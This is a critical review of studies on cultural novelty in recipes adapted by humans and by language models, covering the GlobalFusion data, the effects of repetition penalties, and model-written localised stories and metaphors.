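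To be included, a dish needed at least two reference recipes and two adaptations. Its name had to be specific enough to identify one dish but general enough to allow variation. The researchers rejected "Curry" as too broad and "Red and Spicy Lentil Curry" as too narrow. They matched local names and spellings, such as crêpes with French pancakes and pierogi with piroshki. They left out foods with very few ingredients, such as bread, because these give a cook little room to be creative. They also left out sauces, which are used in many other dishes, and cocktails, which usually get a new name when a bartender changes them. To cover a range of cuisines, they grouped countries by their most common ingredients and included dishes from every group.

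In GlobalFusion, a dish's "origin" isn't necessarily where it was invented. Both Italy and Mexico count as origin countries for lasagna, with 109 recipes for Italian lasagna and 257 for Mexican lasagna. Mexico qualifies because enough recipe titles pair "Mexican" with "lasagna". This suits a definition of novelty relative to what a community already knows, but it means that the dataset can't show who adapted a dish from whom.

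The number of reference recipes also varies greatly between dishes. The mean is 61 and the standard deviation is 147, so a few dishes have hundreds and many must have only a handful. The 167 Moroccan recipes for couscous are enough to show what Moroccan couscous is usually like, but when there are only two recipes, the "average" is a blend of two texts and the threshold for difference depends on a single comparison.

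### How closely novelty follows distance

Carichon and colleagues report the following correlations between the five measures and the four distances. These are the human baseline.

| Measure | Values | Geography | Language | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | −0.069 | 0.001 | −0.016 | −0.019 |
| Uniqueness | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.166 |
| Difference | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.098 | 0.167 |
| New surprise | 0.158 | 0.201 | 0.191 | 0.274 |
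| Divergent surprise | 0.057 | 0.108 | 0.074 | 0.147 |

Seventeen of the twenty correlations are positive. The three exceptions are slight negative correlations between newness and the non-geographic distances, and newness is practically unrelated to geographic distance. New surprise has the strongest correlation with every distance. Newness and new surprise both count things that the references lack, but their results may differ because an unfamiliar ingredient may appear only once in a recipe, which is too few times to count towards newness but enough to create several new pairings.

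Premise 2 is therefore right about the direction, at least for four of the measures, but the relation is weak. The largest correlation, 0.274 between new surprise and religious distance, accounts for about 7.5% of the variation. The median of the twenty correlations is about 0.12, which accounts for 1.4%. Someone who guessed that, of two random adaptations, the one from the more distant country has the higher novelty score would be right about 59% of the time for the strongest correlation and 54% for a typical one, compared with 50% by chance. These percentages assume that the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

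The researchers also used regression, which combines several measurements to predict each distance. R-squared, the share of variation that the prediction accounts for, was 0.054 for values, 0.060 for language, 0.097 for geography and 0.145 for religion. These figures somewhat overstate how well the novelty measures predict distance, because the regressions also include the share of new ingredients, the length of the recipe and the variety of its vocabulary. In the regressions, uniqueness has no detectable relation with values distance (p = 0.97) and new surprise has a negative relation with distance in kilometres, although both correlations are positive when taken alone.

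Carichon and colleagues acknowledge that the R-squared values are low. They reply that a written recipe only partly describes one cultural product and can't contain everything that separates two cultures, so the measures capture a small portion of cultural difference. This seems a fair defence of the measures, since nobody would expect recipes to reveal a country's religion, for example. A correlation that is small across single recipes can also be clear on average, because averaging over many recipes for each pair of countries would cancel much of the variation between individual cooks. The paper doesn't report such averages, so it is unknown how clear the pattern would become.

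The p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. All recipes for the same pair of countries have the same cultural distance, so 100,000 recipes provide far fewer than 100,000 independent observations. If the effective number were only 1,000, the standard error (the typical error from chance alone) would be about 0.03. The correlation of 0.274 would still be clearly above zero, but the correlation of 0.057 between divergent surprise and values distance would not.

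### Could something else explain the correlations?

Part of the relation may come from the difference between home and foreign recipes. The researchers took some of each origin country's recipes out of the reference set and added them to the adaptations, where they make up about 7% of the total. A Moroccan recipe for Moroccan couscous has a cultural distance of zero and will usually be less novel than a foreign one. If the correlations include these home recipes, as the description suggests, they could be positive even if distance made no difference among the foreign versions. For example, if home recipes scored one standard deviation lower than foreign ones, and the average distance to a foreign country were twice the standard deviation of those distances, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.12, as large as several in the table. These numbers are invented, and the real gap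 could be smaller. Recalculating the correlations for foreign versions only would show whether distance matters among them, and would be a better test of premise 2.

Harzing's objection also applies here. GlobalFusion covers many origin and target countries, which makes it much better than a study of one country, but Mexico, Italy, Greece and the United States supply an outsize share of the recipes. Recipes that people label Mexican might add the same unusual words whatever the original dish is. If Mexico is also far from most of the origin countries, novelty will rise with distance because of Mexico. The published regressions lack the usual remedy, a term for each origin and target country, which would separate the effect of distance from the habits of particular cuisines.

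New ingredients are another part of the explanation. New surprise has a correlation of 0.611 with the share of a recipe's ingredients that are new. (The printed table seems to have this column's heading swapped with the one for the number of reference recipes, because the paper's discussion makes sense only if they are switched back.) Carichon and colleagues estimated how much of each measure's link with distance runs through the new ingredients. By their figures, the share for new surprise is about three quarters for geography, half for religion, a quarter for language and almost nothing for values. They used mediation analysis, which is meant for tracing causes, and treated cultural distance as the outcome. Recipes presumably don't cause the distance between countries, so these fractions show only how much the measurements overlap.

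The researchers answer that changing ingredients is one way people innovate with food, as the participants in Guerrero's focus groups said, so a measure of culinary novelty should detect it. This is convincing, since jerk seasoning is a large part of what makes the Jamaican couscous Jamaican. But if most of the link with geographic distance comes from new ingredients, a much simpler measure, the share of ingredients that the references lack, might do nearly as well, and the elaborate comparison of word pairs would add little for that distance.

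However, the ingredients in human adaptations were most like those typical of the dish's origin country, even though the recipes carried another country's name. Carichon and colleagues found this in their 2026 follow-up by comparing each recipe's ingredients with typical ingredient profiles for different countries, giving more weight to ingredients that are distinctive of a country. Yet in GlobalFusion, the foreign versions of an average dish use 316 different ingredients, about 290 of which are missing from the references. Both results can hold if most versions share a small core, such as couscous, onion and oil, and each cook adds a few ingredients that hardly anyone else uses.

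Text length has a less obvious influence. After processing, adaptations from other countries are slightly longer than recipes from the origin country, at 72 words against 69. Controlling for length slightly strengthens the links between distance and uniqueness, difference and both kinds of surprise, so length can't explain those links. Length matters more for newness, where controlling for it makes the already tiny link with religious distance no longer significant.

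The country labels are a more serious problem. Each label comes from the recipe's title, and all the recipes come from English-language websites. A title with "Thai-Inspired" in it strongly suggests that the writer isn't claiming to cook as people do in Thailand. Carichon and colleagues defend recipes as easier to classify than films or novels, because users state the country themselves. They also mention "Indian curry", a British dish, and say that they corrected the misattributions they found but may have missed others.

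If the labels were wrong at random, the true relation would be stronger than the measured one, but the errors are probably not random. A family in Kingston that regularly makes couscous would most likely just call it couscous, so their recipe would never enter the dataset, while a food writer in Ohio would call a dish "Jamaican Chicken Couscous" because it contains jerk seasoning. Selecting recipes by title therefore favours those with obvious national markers, and writers may use more of these markers for countries that seem more exotic to their readers. The correlations could then partly reflect how English-speaking food writers signal foreignness, which is also a human pattern but a different one from how Jamaicans adapt Moroccan food.

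Carichon and colleagues acknowledge that using only English data is a limitation, but say that multilingual recipe collections are scarce and that translating recipes could introduce biases, such as altered phrasing. They also had few recipes from Africa, South America and Oceania, so they had the least data for many of the countries where a test of cultural distance would be most informative.

The human baseline is a modest target for a language model. Human recipes show hardly any pattern for newness, and to match them on new surprise a model would need correlations of only about 0.16 to 0.27. A model should even have an advantage, because the human recipes come from thousands of writers whose personal habits add variation unrelated to cultural distance, while a single model writes all its recipes in much the same way. If a model took cultural distance into account at all, its correlations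 could easily be higher than the human ones. This makes it more striking that the models' correlations for new surprise are negative in the 2026 follow-up.

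## How language models adapt the same dishes

Premise 3 is that human adaptations become more novel as cultural distance grows, but model-written ones do not. In February 2026, Carichon and colleagues tested this by having eight language models adapt the dishes in GlobalFusion and scoring the results with the same five novelty measures. Earlier researchers had mostly studied whether models' adaptations were good, which requires someone to judge them.

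### Earlier tests of recipe adaptation

Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Adaptation of Recipes*, had GPT-4 and other systems adapt recipes between Chinese and English. GPT-4 did well at adapting Chinese recipes into English but did worse than humans at adapting English recipes into Chinese. Hu, Maistro and Hershcovich, in *Bridging Cultures in the Kitchen*, built a test in which systems search for an existing recipe from the target culture instead of generating one. A recipe found this way already suits local cooking, so the difficulty is finding one that still counts as the same dish.

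In *Culinary Class Wars*, Lee, Gim and colleagues (2024) covered many more cuisines. They combined 20 base dishes, such as burgers and pancakes, with 40 cuisines, including religious ones like Kosher and historical ones like Aztec. Six open models each wrote a recipe for each of the 800 combinations, 4,800 in total. Nine models then rated the recipes from 1 to 5 on how well they kept the essence of the base dish, how well they reflected the target cuisine, and how well they balanced the two.

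Ratings for reflecting the target cuisine were much higher than those for the other two criteria. Ethiopian recipes, which relied heavily on the spice mix berbere, had the lowest average of any cuisine for keeping the base dish (3.10). Kosher recipes scored highest on all three criteria, but apparently because the judges rewarded the word "certified", which was one of the most frequent in those recipes.

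These ratings are rough. They differed from human ratings by 0.5 to 1.8 points on average, depending on the judge and the criterion, and the human raters weren't culinary experts either. Llama 2's ratings were closest to the human ones, though it is an old and fairly weak model. Lee and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 and the human raters were both lenient because they had little culinary knowledge.

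### The 2026 experiment

For each dish in GlobalFusion, Carichon and colleagues had every model write versions for the same countries that had a human version. In the basic prompt, they asked for, say, a "creative Jamaican version" of couscous, with a title, an ingredient list and instructions, all in English. The instructions had to use only the listed ingredients.

Most prompts contained one of ten keywords or phrases: "novel", "unique", "new", "different", "surprising", "creative, desirable and useful", "original", "authentic", "traditional" or "prototypical". Some defined the keyword or began by telling the model that it was knowledgeable about the country's culture. Others left out the country.

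| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Type, as the researchers describe it | Valid recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | 70 | English only, instruction-tuned | 196,324 |
| Gemma 2 | Google DeepMind | 27 | English only, instruction-tuned | 197,446 |
| Gemma 3 | Google DeepMind | 27 | multilingual, instruction-tuned | 196,116 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 32 | multilingual, instruction-tuned | 189,483 |
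| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 30 | multilingual, enhanced reasoning | 192,731 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Microsoft | 5.6 | multilingual, also takes images | 189,062 |
| Orion Chat | OrionStar | 14 | multilingual, conversational | 22,728 |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute | 40 | four languages, not instruction-tuned | 116,887 |

All eight models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. Together they produced about 1.3 million valid recipes. The researchers say that there are 44 recipes for every combination of dish and country. With 500 dishes and about 19 countries per dish, each model should have written over 400,000 recipes, but the largest number in the table is less than half that. Either the researchers discarded more than half of the recipes or they used fewer combinations than they described.

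Falcon and Orion did badly, with instructions shorter than 50 tokens in about 44% of their recipes, compared with 15% for Gemma 2 and under 4% for the others. Carichon and colleagues blame a lack of instruction tuning, which could explain Falcon's results but not Orion's, because Orion Chat is a chat model by their own description. The other six models provide nearly all the usable evidence.

### Two settings that affect every recipe

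Carichon and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the models always picked the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. A model should therefore write the same recipe whenever it is given the same prompt, and its 44 versions of a dish differ only because the prompts differ.

They also applied a penalty of 1.4 to stop the models from repeating themselves. The usual repetition penalty works on the score s that a model gives each possible next token. If the token has already appeared, a penalty θ changes its score to

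s′ = s / θ if s is positive, or s′ = s · θ if s is negative.

Suppose a model is writing "chop the ..." and gives "onion" a score of 14 and "shallot" a score of 11. Without a penalty, "onion" is about 20 times as likely. If the word "onion" has already appeared, a penalty of 1.4 lowers its score to 10, and a model at temperature 0 will write "shallot". With a penalty of 1.2, a more common setting, "onion" would score 11.7 and still win. (The scores are invented, and real models often split words into smaller pieces.)

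The penalty could affect most of the study's results, although Carichon and colleagues don't discuss this. A model writes its ingredient list before its instructions, so the penalty already applies to every ingredient's name when the instructions begin. Good instructions repeat those names. The human recipe for Moroccan couscous printed in the 2025 study uses "lamb" five times. The novelty measures use only the instructions and count words without regard to meaning, so a switch from "lamb" to "meat" raises the score even if the dish is the same.

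This may have happened. All the models had trouble using the listed ingredients in their instructions, and some properly used less than 20% of them when adapting a dish for another country. Carichon and colleagues present this as a weakness of the models, but a penalty on ingredient names would probably have the same effect.

The researchers ran the models with a program called vLLM. According to its documentation, its repetition penalty also applies to words in the prompt. *Sampling Parameters*, the documentation of an offshoot called nm-vllm, gives the same rule, so it is probably not a recent change. If the prompt asks for a Jamaican couscous, the words "Jamaican" and "couscous" are penalized from the first word of the title. However, the researchers mention only a "penalty threshold", so they may have used one of vLLM's two other penalties. Those don't apply to words in the prompt, but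 they still make a model less likely to repeat its own ingredient list.

Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that a repetition penalty set too high can keep a model from using tokens it needs often, even spaces and full stops. They add that recent chat models largely don't need such a penalty. In *RAP*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested twelve open models on question answering and translation, and also caution that an excessive penalty can reduce quality. Neither group tested recipes. The most direct check would be to regenerate the recipes without the penalty.

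### Novelty and cultural distance, measure by measure

For each model, Carichon and colleagues correlated each novelty measure with each of the four cultural distances. The correlations differ a good deal between novelty measures.

- Newness: most models match the human correlations or slightly exceed them.
- Uniqueness: the models' novelty rises with distance, but much less than in human recipes.
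- Divergent surprise: the relation is again weaker than in human recipes, and it is negative for the models that the researchers class as not instruction-tuned.
- Difference: the correlation is negative for every model outside the Gemma family, and negligible for the two Gemma models.
- New surprise: the correlation is negative for all eight models.

Matching humans on newness is no achievement, since human newness hardly varies with distance. A model can match them by ignoring cultural distance entirely.

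The results for uniqueness fit premise 3 less well. Carichon and colleagues write in their abstract that the divergence of model recipes does not correlate with cultural distance, but in their conclusion they call the novelty "weakly correlated" with it, which fits their results better. They also stress that the models fail on the two measures with the strongest human correlations, new surprise and difference. In the 2025 data, however, the human correlation for uniqueness is about as strong as the one for difference, so the models partly reproduce one of these two human patterns.

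Statistical significance doesn't help much here, because with about 190,000 recipes per model even a correlation of 0.005 counts as significant.

### Scores near the ceiling

Another problem with the results for difference is that several models already score almost 1, the maximum, because difference is a share of the reference recipes. The scores below are averages over the seven keywords for which Carichon and colleagues give figures, with the models in order of recipe length.

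| Model | Average length (tokens) | Newness | Difference | New surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 61 | 0.037 | 0.525 | 0.490 |
| Orion | 66 | 0.036 | 0.950 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 | 114 | 0.025 | 0.761 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3 | 199 | 0.009 | 0.968 | 0.904 |
| Gemma 3 | 274 | 0.006 | 0.951 | 0.889 |
| Phi-4 | 303 | 0.005 | 0.989 | 0.946 |
| Qwen2.5 | 393 | 0.005 | 0.996 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3 | 425 | 0.008 | 0.997 | 0.971 |

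Qwen3 averages 0.997 on difference, so at most 3% of its recipes can score 0.9 or lower. Nearly every recipe it writes is far from nearly every reference recipe, whether the target country is close or distant. Any correlation for Qwen3 must therefore depend almost entirely on a few unusual recipes. The measure was built for human recipes and has too little range for these models. Gemma 2 scores much further below the maximum than the other well-behaved models, and it belongs to the only family without a negative correlation.

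The table also shows that the scores depend on length. Across the eight models, new surprise almost always rises with recipe length (rank correlation 0.95), while newness mostly falls. A longer text contains more pairs of neighbouring words, so more of them will be missing from the references. It also gives each word a smaller share of the total, so fewer words stand out enough to count towards newness. Human recipes average about 70 words after processing. Even if processing removed half of Qwen3's tokens, its recipes would still be about three times as long as human ones.

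These differences in length can't by themselves explain the correlations, because the researchers calculated each correlation within a single model. Length would affect a correlation only if that model wrote longer or shorter recipes for distant countries. The researchers adjusted for length in the 2025 study, but they report no such adjustment for the model recipes.

### Why new surprise reverses

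The study's most striking result is the negative correlation for new surprise. It appears in all eight models, including Falcon and Gemma 2, which are well below the ceiling. Taken literally, it means that models combine ingredients and actions in less novel ways for distant countries than for nearby ones, which would be very strange.

A negative correlation between novelty and distance could arise even if a model's novelty doesn't depend on the target country at all, a possibility Carichon and colleagues don't consider. Scores would still vary from dish to dish, because a dish with few reference recipes has few known word pairs, so almost any text about it will contain new ones. If Polish dishes have few references and mostly European adaptations, while Mexican dishes have many references and adaptations from all over the world, then novelty would be higher at shorter distances even though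 distance had no effect on the model's output. Comparing only versions of the same dish would remove this effect.

The human recipes cover the same dishes, so the same effect should lower their correlation too, yet it is positive. Even if this explanation is right, people respond to cultural distance in a way that the models don't, or do much less. That supports premise 3, but we may not be able to infer anything about how models adapt recipes from the negative sign of their correlation.

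### High novelty even at home

Carichon and colleagues also found that the models' recipes diverge more from the reference recipes than human recipes do on every measure of novelty, except that Falcon scores below humans on some. This happens even when a model writes a Moroccan recipe for Moroccan couscous, where there is nothing to adapt. The gap between models and humans is largest for newness.

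This shows that the models' texts differ from human recipes, but the dishes they describe may not. Because the references are all human-written, any writing habit specific to models counts as novelty, as do the extra length and any synonyms forced by the penalty. Carichon and colleagues list the lack of a model-written baseline among their limitations. Comparing a model's recipe for Jamaican couscous with the same model's recipe for Moroccan couscous would cancel out most of these habits.

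They also found that on most measures the models' excess over humans is smaller for foreign versions than for home ones. They conclude that human divergence increases when people adapt a dish, while the models' divergence stays the same. But they report the excess as a percentage of the human score, which can shrink even when both scores rise equally. Suppose humans score 0.40 on home versions and 0.44 on foreign ones, while a model scores 0.50 and 0.54. Both rise by 0.04, but the model's excess falls from 25% to 23%. The raw scores for home and foreign recipes would show whether the models' divergence stays the same.

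Premise 3 therefore holds in a weaker form than the abstract suggests. On four of the five measures, the novelty of these models' recipes either follows cultural distance less closely than human novelty does or falls as distance grows. The evidence is strongest for new surprise and uniqueness, because difference scores are bunched near their maximum and human newness has no clear pattern for the models to match. These results all depend on one penalty setting and on prompts and recipes in English. The human recipes are also in English, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the models might behave differently in Arabic or Thai.

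### "Traditional" and "creative" prompts

The models hardly distinguished between requests for traditional and surprising recipes, though a person who asks for a traditional couscous presumably wants something closer to the usual recipe. For recipes from the origin country, Carichon and colleagues compared prompts containing "authentic", "traditional" or "prototypical" with prompts containing words such as "novel" and "surprising". The differences were small, and their direction depended on the model and the measure.

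Individual keywords for creativity didn't matter much either, except for Gemma 2, whose score for difference ranged from 0.659 for "original" to 0.823 for "surprising". "Original" is ambiguous, since the original version of a dish can be the first or a very unusual one, and the researchers left it out of their comparison between tradition and creativity. But "novel", which isn't ambiguous in this way, also gave Gemma 2 a fairly low score (0.714).

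Carichon and colleagues suggest that models pursue novelty by adding unusual words and lose what is culturally specific in the process. The penalty and the models' usual style may also have pushed every recipe so far from the references that one word in the prompt could add little. GlobalFusion doesn't sort human recipes into traditional and creative ones, so nobody knows how large the difference would be for people on these measures. Under the test's settings, asking for a traditional recipe didn't reliably bring the text closer to how people write the dish.

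### The wrong country in the title

The models' titles often named the wrong country. When the prompt didn't mention a country, 25 to 50% of the titles were wrong, depending on the model. When it did, the error rate was still 15 to 40%. Most mistakes named another country in the same region. Models often named China instead of Taiwan or Japan, Morocco instead of Tunisia, and Italy or Mexico instead of Spain. Carichon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models blur the boundaries between cultures.

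When the prompt doesn't name a country, some of the models' apparent errors may not be mistakes. For example, GlobalFusion counts lasagna as both Italian and Mexican. A model asked for a traditional lasagna will probably call it Italian, which matches one entry but contradicts the other.

Errors look much worse when the prompt names the country, but the penalty may cause some of them. If the penalty applies to words in the prompt, it makes "Tunisian" less likely where the model should write it, and the next most likely word may well be "Moroccan". This would also explain why the mistakes stay within a region. The errors would still show which countries a model is most likely to swap, but their rate would be a poor measure of how often a model gets the country wrong under normal settings.

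The researchers add that the countries that appear most often in these mistakes, including South Korea, Morocco and Thailand, are the best represented in GlobalFusion. But their 2025 study lists the top five as Mexico, Italy, Greece, the United States and Germany. The models may still make these mistakes more often with popular cuisines, but a country's share of the dataset doesn't explain them well, and the models in this study weren't trained on GlobalFusion.

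### Which ingredients the models keep

Finally, Carichon and colleagues calculated two measures of ingredient use, starting with recipes for the origin country. Overlap is the percentage of a recipe's ingredients that appear somewhere in the human references, and preservation is the percentage of the references' ingredients that the new recipes retain. The researchers report that models have higher overlap than humans but lower preservation, meaning that models mostly use familiar ingredients but leave out many that people consider essential.

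For the six well-behaved models, 78 to 97% of the ingredients in their home recipes are already in the references, depending on the region. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models make recipes novel by adding unusual ingredients. Much of the extra divergence probably comes from other words in the instructions, such as cooking terms, descriptions and synonyms.

The result for preservation is doubtful because the human figure is hard to reconcile with earlier data. Carichon and colleagues say that people preserve almost all the ingredients. But in the counts published with their 2025 dataset, the reference recipes for an average dish contain about 136 different ingredients, and the home recipes set aside for comparison contain about 49. Of those 49, 23 are new, so the home recipes preserve only 26 of the 136, or about a fifth. The 2026 study must have counted or matched ingredients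 differently, but it doesn't explain how. For example, if the human recipes included the references themselves, near-perfect preservation would be guaranteed.

The regional results also contradict the text. Carichon and colleagues write that preservation is lowest for East Asia and South America and better for Europe, North America and Asia. Their table has no row for East Asia, and Asia does well. Averaged over the six models, preservation is lowest for the Middle East (70%) and South America (73%), followed by Europe and Africa (both 79%), and highest for the Caribbean (85%). "East Asia" may be a slip for "Middle East". A bigger problem is that these averages don't fit their explanation that less represented regions lose the most, since Europe does no better than Africa and the Caribbean does best.

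### A shift towards the target country

The study's most convincing finding about ingredients is that human adaptations have ingredient profiles closest to those of the dish's origin country, while the models' adaptations are farther from that country and closer to the target country. The study's couscous example therefore seems fairly typical.

The repetition penalty is less of a problem for this result than for the novelty scores, because the researchers compared ingredients, which a model lists before it has had much chance to repeat itself. The name of the dish is an exception. It appears in the prompt, so the penalty may have made models less likely to list couscous as an ingredient of couscous. That could weaken a recipe's link to Morocco, but it would be unlikely to make the recipe more Jamaican.

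The result also agrees with the ratings collected by Lee and colleagues, who found that models were better at reflecting the target cuisine than at keeping the original dish. Their study used different prompts, mostly different models and a completely different scoring method, so the agreement gives the result some support.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the models rather than the prompts. The prompts asked for an "authentic" or "traditional" Jamaican version, so heavy use of Jamaican ingredients was a reasonable response. The human writers had no such instructions. Many were probably English-speaking food writers who added jerk seasoning to a couscous they already knew how to make, and so kept most of the original. A prompt that asked a model to keep the dish recognisably Moroccan might produce a balance much closer to the human recipes, but Carichon and colleagues don't report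 testing one.

They also argue that the models rely on a small set of ingredients that are common everywhere. Salt "to taste" appears in 30% of the models' recipes, onion in 27% and garlic in 23%, followed by plain salt, oil and sugar. The researchers see such phrases as generic placeholders that replace more specific ingredients, such as Sichuan pepper or cassava flour. But human cooks also use plenty of salt, onion and garlic, and "salt to taste" is a stock phrase in English-language recipes. Without the same count for GlobalFusion, these figures don't show whether the models' recipes are more generic than the human ones.

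## Stories and metaphors for different countries

The recipe result might be specific to recipes, or to one unusual penalty setting. Stories make a good second test because adapting a story for another country involves more decisions than adapting a recipe. The writer may need to change only the names and places, or also the plot and the characters' values.

### Templated and holistic localisation

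Localisation means fitting a text to readers in a particular place. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two forms of it with stories about honesty for an American and an Indian child. In one, templated localisation, the writer swaps names and objects into a shared plot. In the American version, Mark stops at a coffee shop in Chicago after baseball practice and pays ten dollars for a sandwich. Outside, he notices that the cashier gave him too much change, so he goes back and returns it. The Indian version uses nearly the same sentences, with Biren, a tea shop in Bangalore, cricket practice, fifty rupees and a samosa swapped in.

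Holistic localisation can also change the plot, values and setting. Mark's and Biren's stories now differ in ways that no list of substitutions could produce. Mark finds an extra five-dollar bill in his change outside a bagel shop in Pittsburgh. Biren, a driver in Mumbai, is tired and almost home after a short ride that took 45 minutes in traffic when he sees that his last passenger left a bag behind, and he turns round to return it.

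The two forms differ in degree. Even in the holistic pair, both stories end with someone giving back what isn't theirs, because both are about honesty. Templated localisation is sometimes the right choice, for example when a teacher wants the same arithmetic problem with more familiar names. It becomes a problem if a model uses it for every request.

### Removing the words that mark a country

To find out which form models use, Bhatt and colleagues had five models write children's stories in English on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote five stories per prompt, for a total of 120,625. They took 90 of the topics, such as corruption and recognition, from frameworks that describe how values differ between cultures, so there was good reason for the plots to vary.

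They first scored how strongly each word was associated with each nationality. The score is a normalised version of the pointwise mutual information that Carichon and colleagues used for pairs of words in recipes:

NPMI(w, c) = log[ p(w, c) / (p(w) · p(c)) ] / −log p(w, c)

Here w is a word and c is a nationality. The score is 0 if the word is as common in that nationality's stories as in the others, and rises as the word becomes more concentrated there. It reaches 1 only if the word and nationality always occur together. "Samosa" would score high for India, while "honest" would probably score near zero for every country.

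Next, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that assigns each story to one of the 193 nationalities. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of stories labeled Indian that are Indian with the share of Indian stories that the classifier finds. For GPT-4o Mini's stories, the F1 was 0.968, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give 0.005. The researchers then replaced each nationality's highest-scoring words with blanks, adding more blanks until the classifier did no better than chance. For GPT-4o Mini, that took 11% of the vocabulary. Blanking out random words lowered the score more slowly.

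Finally, they measured how alike the masked stories were. One of their measures compares the sets of four-word sequences in two stories, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity score is the number of four-word sequences that two stories share, divided by the number that appear in either. "A cat sat on the table" and "A dog sat on the floor" share no four-word sequences, so they score 0. If "cat", "table", "dog" and "floor" are national markers, masking them makes the two sentences identical, and the score rises to 1.

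| Model | Vocabulary masked to reach chance | Similarity across nationalities, before → after masking | As a share of similarity within a nationality, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 0.0299 → 0.0376 | 71% → 81% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 11% | 0.0161 → 0.0206 | 74% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.0075 → 0.0125 | 61% → 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.0093 → 0.0125 | 85% → 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 0.0218 → 0.0282 | 64% → 74% |

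Two masked GPT-4o Mini stories on the same topic for different nationalities share only about 2% of their four-word sequences, so the model isn't filling in blanks in a fixed text. The last column is more informative. After masking, GPT-4o Mini's stories for Indian children are 83% as similar to its stories for children of other nationalities as they are to each other. Even before masking, the figure was 74%, so naming a different country in the prompt didn't change the wording much.

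Some phrases did recur across nationalities. "There lived a young boy named", followed by a local name, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, and a sentence in which the hero "became a role model" appeared for 192. In stories for 163 nationalities, the child went to an academy or elementary school with a local-sounding name. One of the South Korean markers in the position of the school's name was "hanbok", a traditional style of dress.

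Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly use templated localisation. The evidence points that way, but "9 to 17% of the vocabulary" is more words than it sounds, because the vocabulary contains every distinct word in all the stories. If it had 40,000 words, 11% would be 4,400 words for each nationality, far more than any one of these stories contains.

The classifier also learned from unmasked stories, in which names and places are easy clues. It could fail on masked stories even if subtler differences remained, so a stricter test would train a new classifier on the masked stories. In all five models, masked stories for the same nationality were still more alike than those for different nationalities, so some differences did remain.

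The 17% for Llama 3.1 8B could mean that this model spreads national differences more widely through a story. But its stories were harder to classify even before masking, with about 81% correct compared with 94% for Llama 3.3 70B, so the differences may simply have been fainter.

The researchers also compared the markers with a list of known stereotypes. They report that for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the matching words were offensive on average. This result is based on very few words. For GPT-4o Mini, less than 2% of any country's markers were on the list. The ten highest averages are all multiples of one third, such as 3.667 for Tunisia and Syria, which would happen if each came from one word scored by three raters.

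### One plot for 236 nationalities

Comparing word sequences can't show whether two stories have the same plot. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, looked for plots by reading. In January 2025 they had GPT-4o Mini write 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities, 11,800 in total, from prompts like "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". (Without the word "potential", the model had sometimes summarised existing novels.)

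The stories for nearly every country have the same plot. The hero lives in a small town or returns to one, finds that the community has lost touch with its past, and fixes this by reviving a tradition, often with a festival. In a story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old dances until the heroine teaches them. In the Norwegian stories, a girl with a name like Freya or Astrid meets a spirit in the forest, who warns her that the village and nature are out of balance. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines".

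Rettberg and Wigers contrast these with Norway's best-known folktales, in which Askeladden, the Ash Lad, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never looks back. The contrast clearly shows the difference between plot and decoration. But old folktales are a poor guide to what Norwegians write today, and the study has no collection of human stories from any country. The researchers closely read only the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories. For the rest, they relied on samples, word counts and colleagues who knew the countries.

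The Palestinian stories don't fit the template as neatly. They often end in community projects, as the others do, and nearly all use an olive tree as a symbol. But in one, soldiers force the villagers into a refugee camp, and in another, an army patrol attacks a group of young men and the conflict is never resolved. These are differences in plot, although the model still avoids direct fighting.

The common plot may not be culturally neutral either. Rettberg and Wigers point out that it resembles the plots of Hallmark films, which are American television movies. They cite a New York Times analysis of 424 such films, in which the heroine returns to the small town where she grew up in 40% of cases. If the model learned the plot from American entertainment, its stories for other countries use an American formula with those countries' names inserted.

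### The same metaphor seventeen times

Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, tested directly for such a default. They had one model, Gemini 3 Flash, complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." with metaphors for time, death, success, family and freedom. For each concept, they asked for 20 metaphors from each of the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil, and 20 from no particular culture. This gave them 600 metaphors, all in English. They turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distances between the embeddings.

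When no culture is stated, the model's metaphors lean towards American ones for some ideas, but not in general. They were closer to the American metaphors than to the other country's in six of the 20 comparisons, including when metaphors for death were compared with those for China, India and Brazil. They were closer to the other country's in two comparisons, and there was no detectable difference in the remaining 12.

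More strikingly, the metaphors for a single country varied more on some topics than on others. Of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, 17 described a clay pot breaking and the air inside merging with the sky. Most of the Chinese metaphors for death described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The Indian metaphors for success were more varied, ranging from stepwells to handwoven textiles to the study of classical music.

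Chang and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the model translates a dominant way of thinking into local expressions. The metaphors for death don't fit that description well. The clay pot comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and the leaf from an old Chinese idiom, so the idea changes with the country as well as the words. But the model lacks range here, because it gives a single image for the Indian view of death, whereas 20 Indian writers would probably have come up with more than a few. This is only a guess, since the study has no human metaphors for comparison.

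### Comparisons with human writers

None of these three studies compares the models' texts with texts that people from those countries wrote for the same task, so they can show that a model's stories are similar, but not that people's stories would be less similar.

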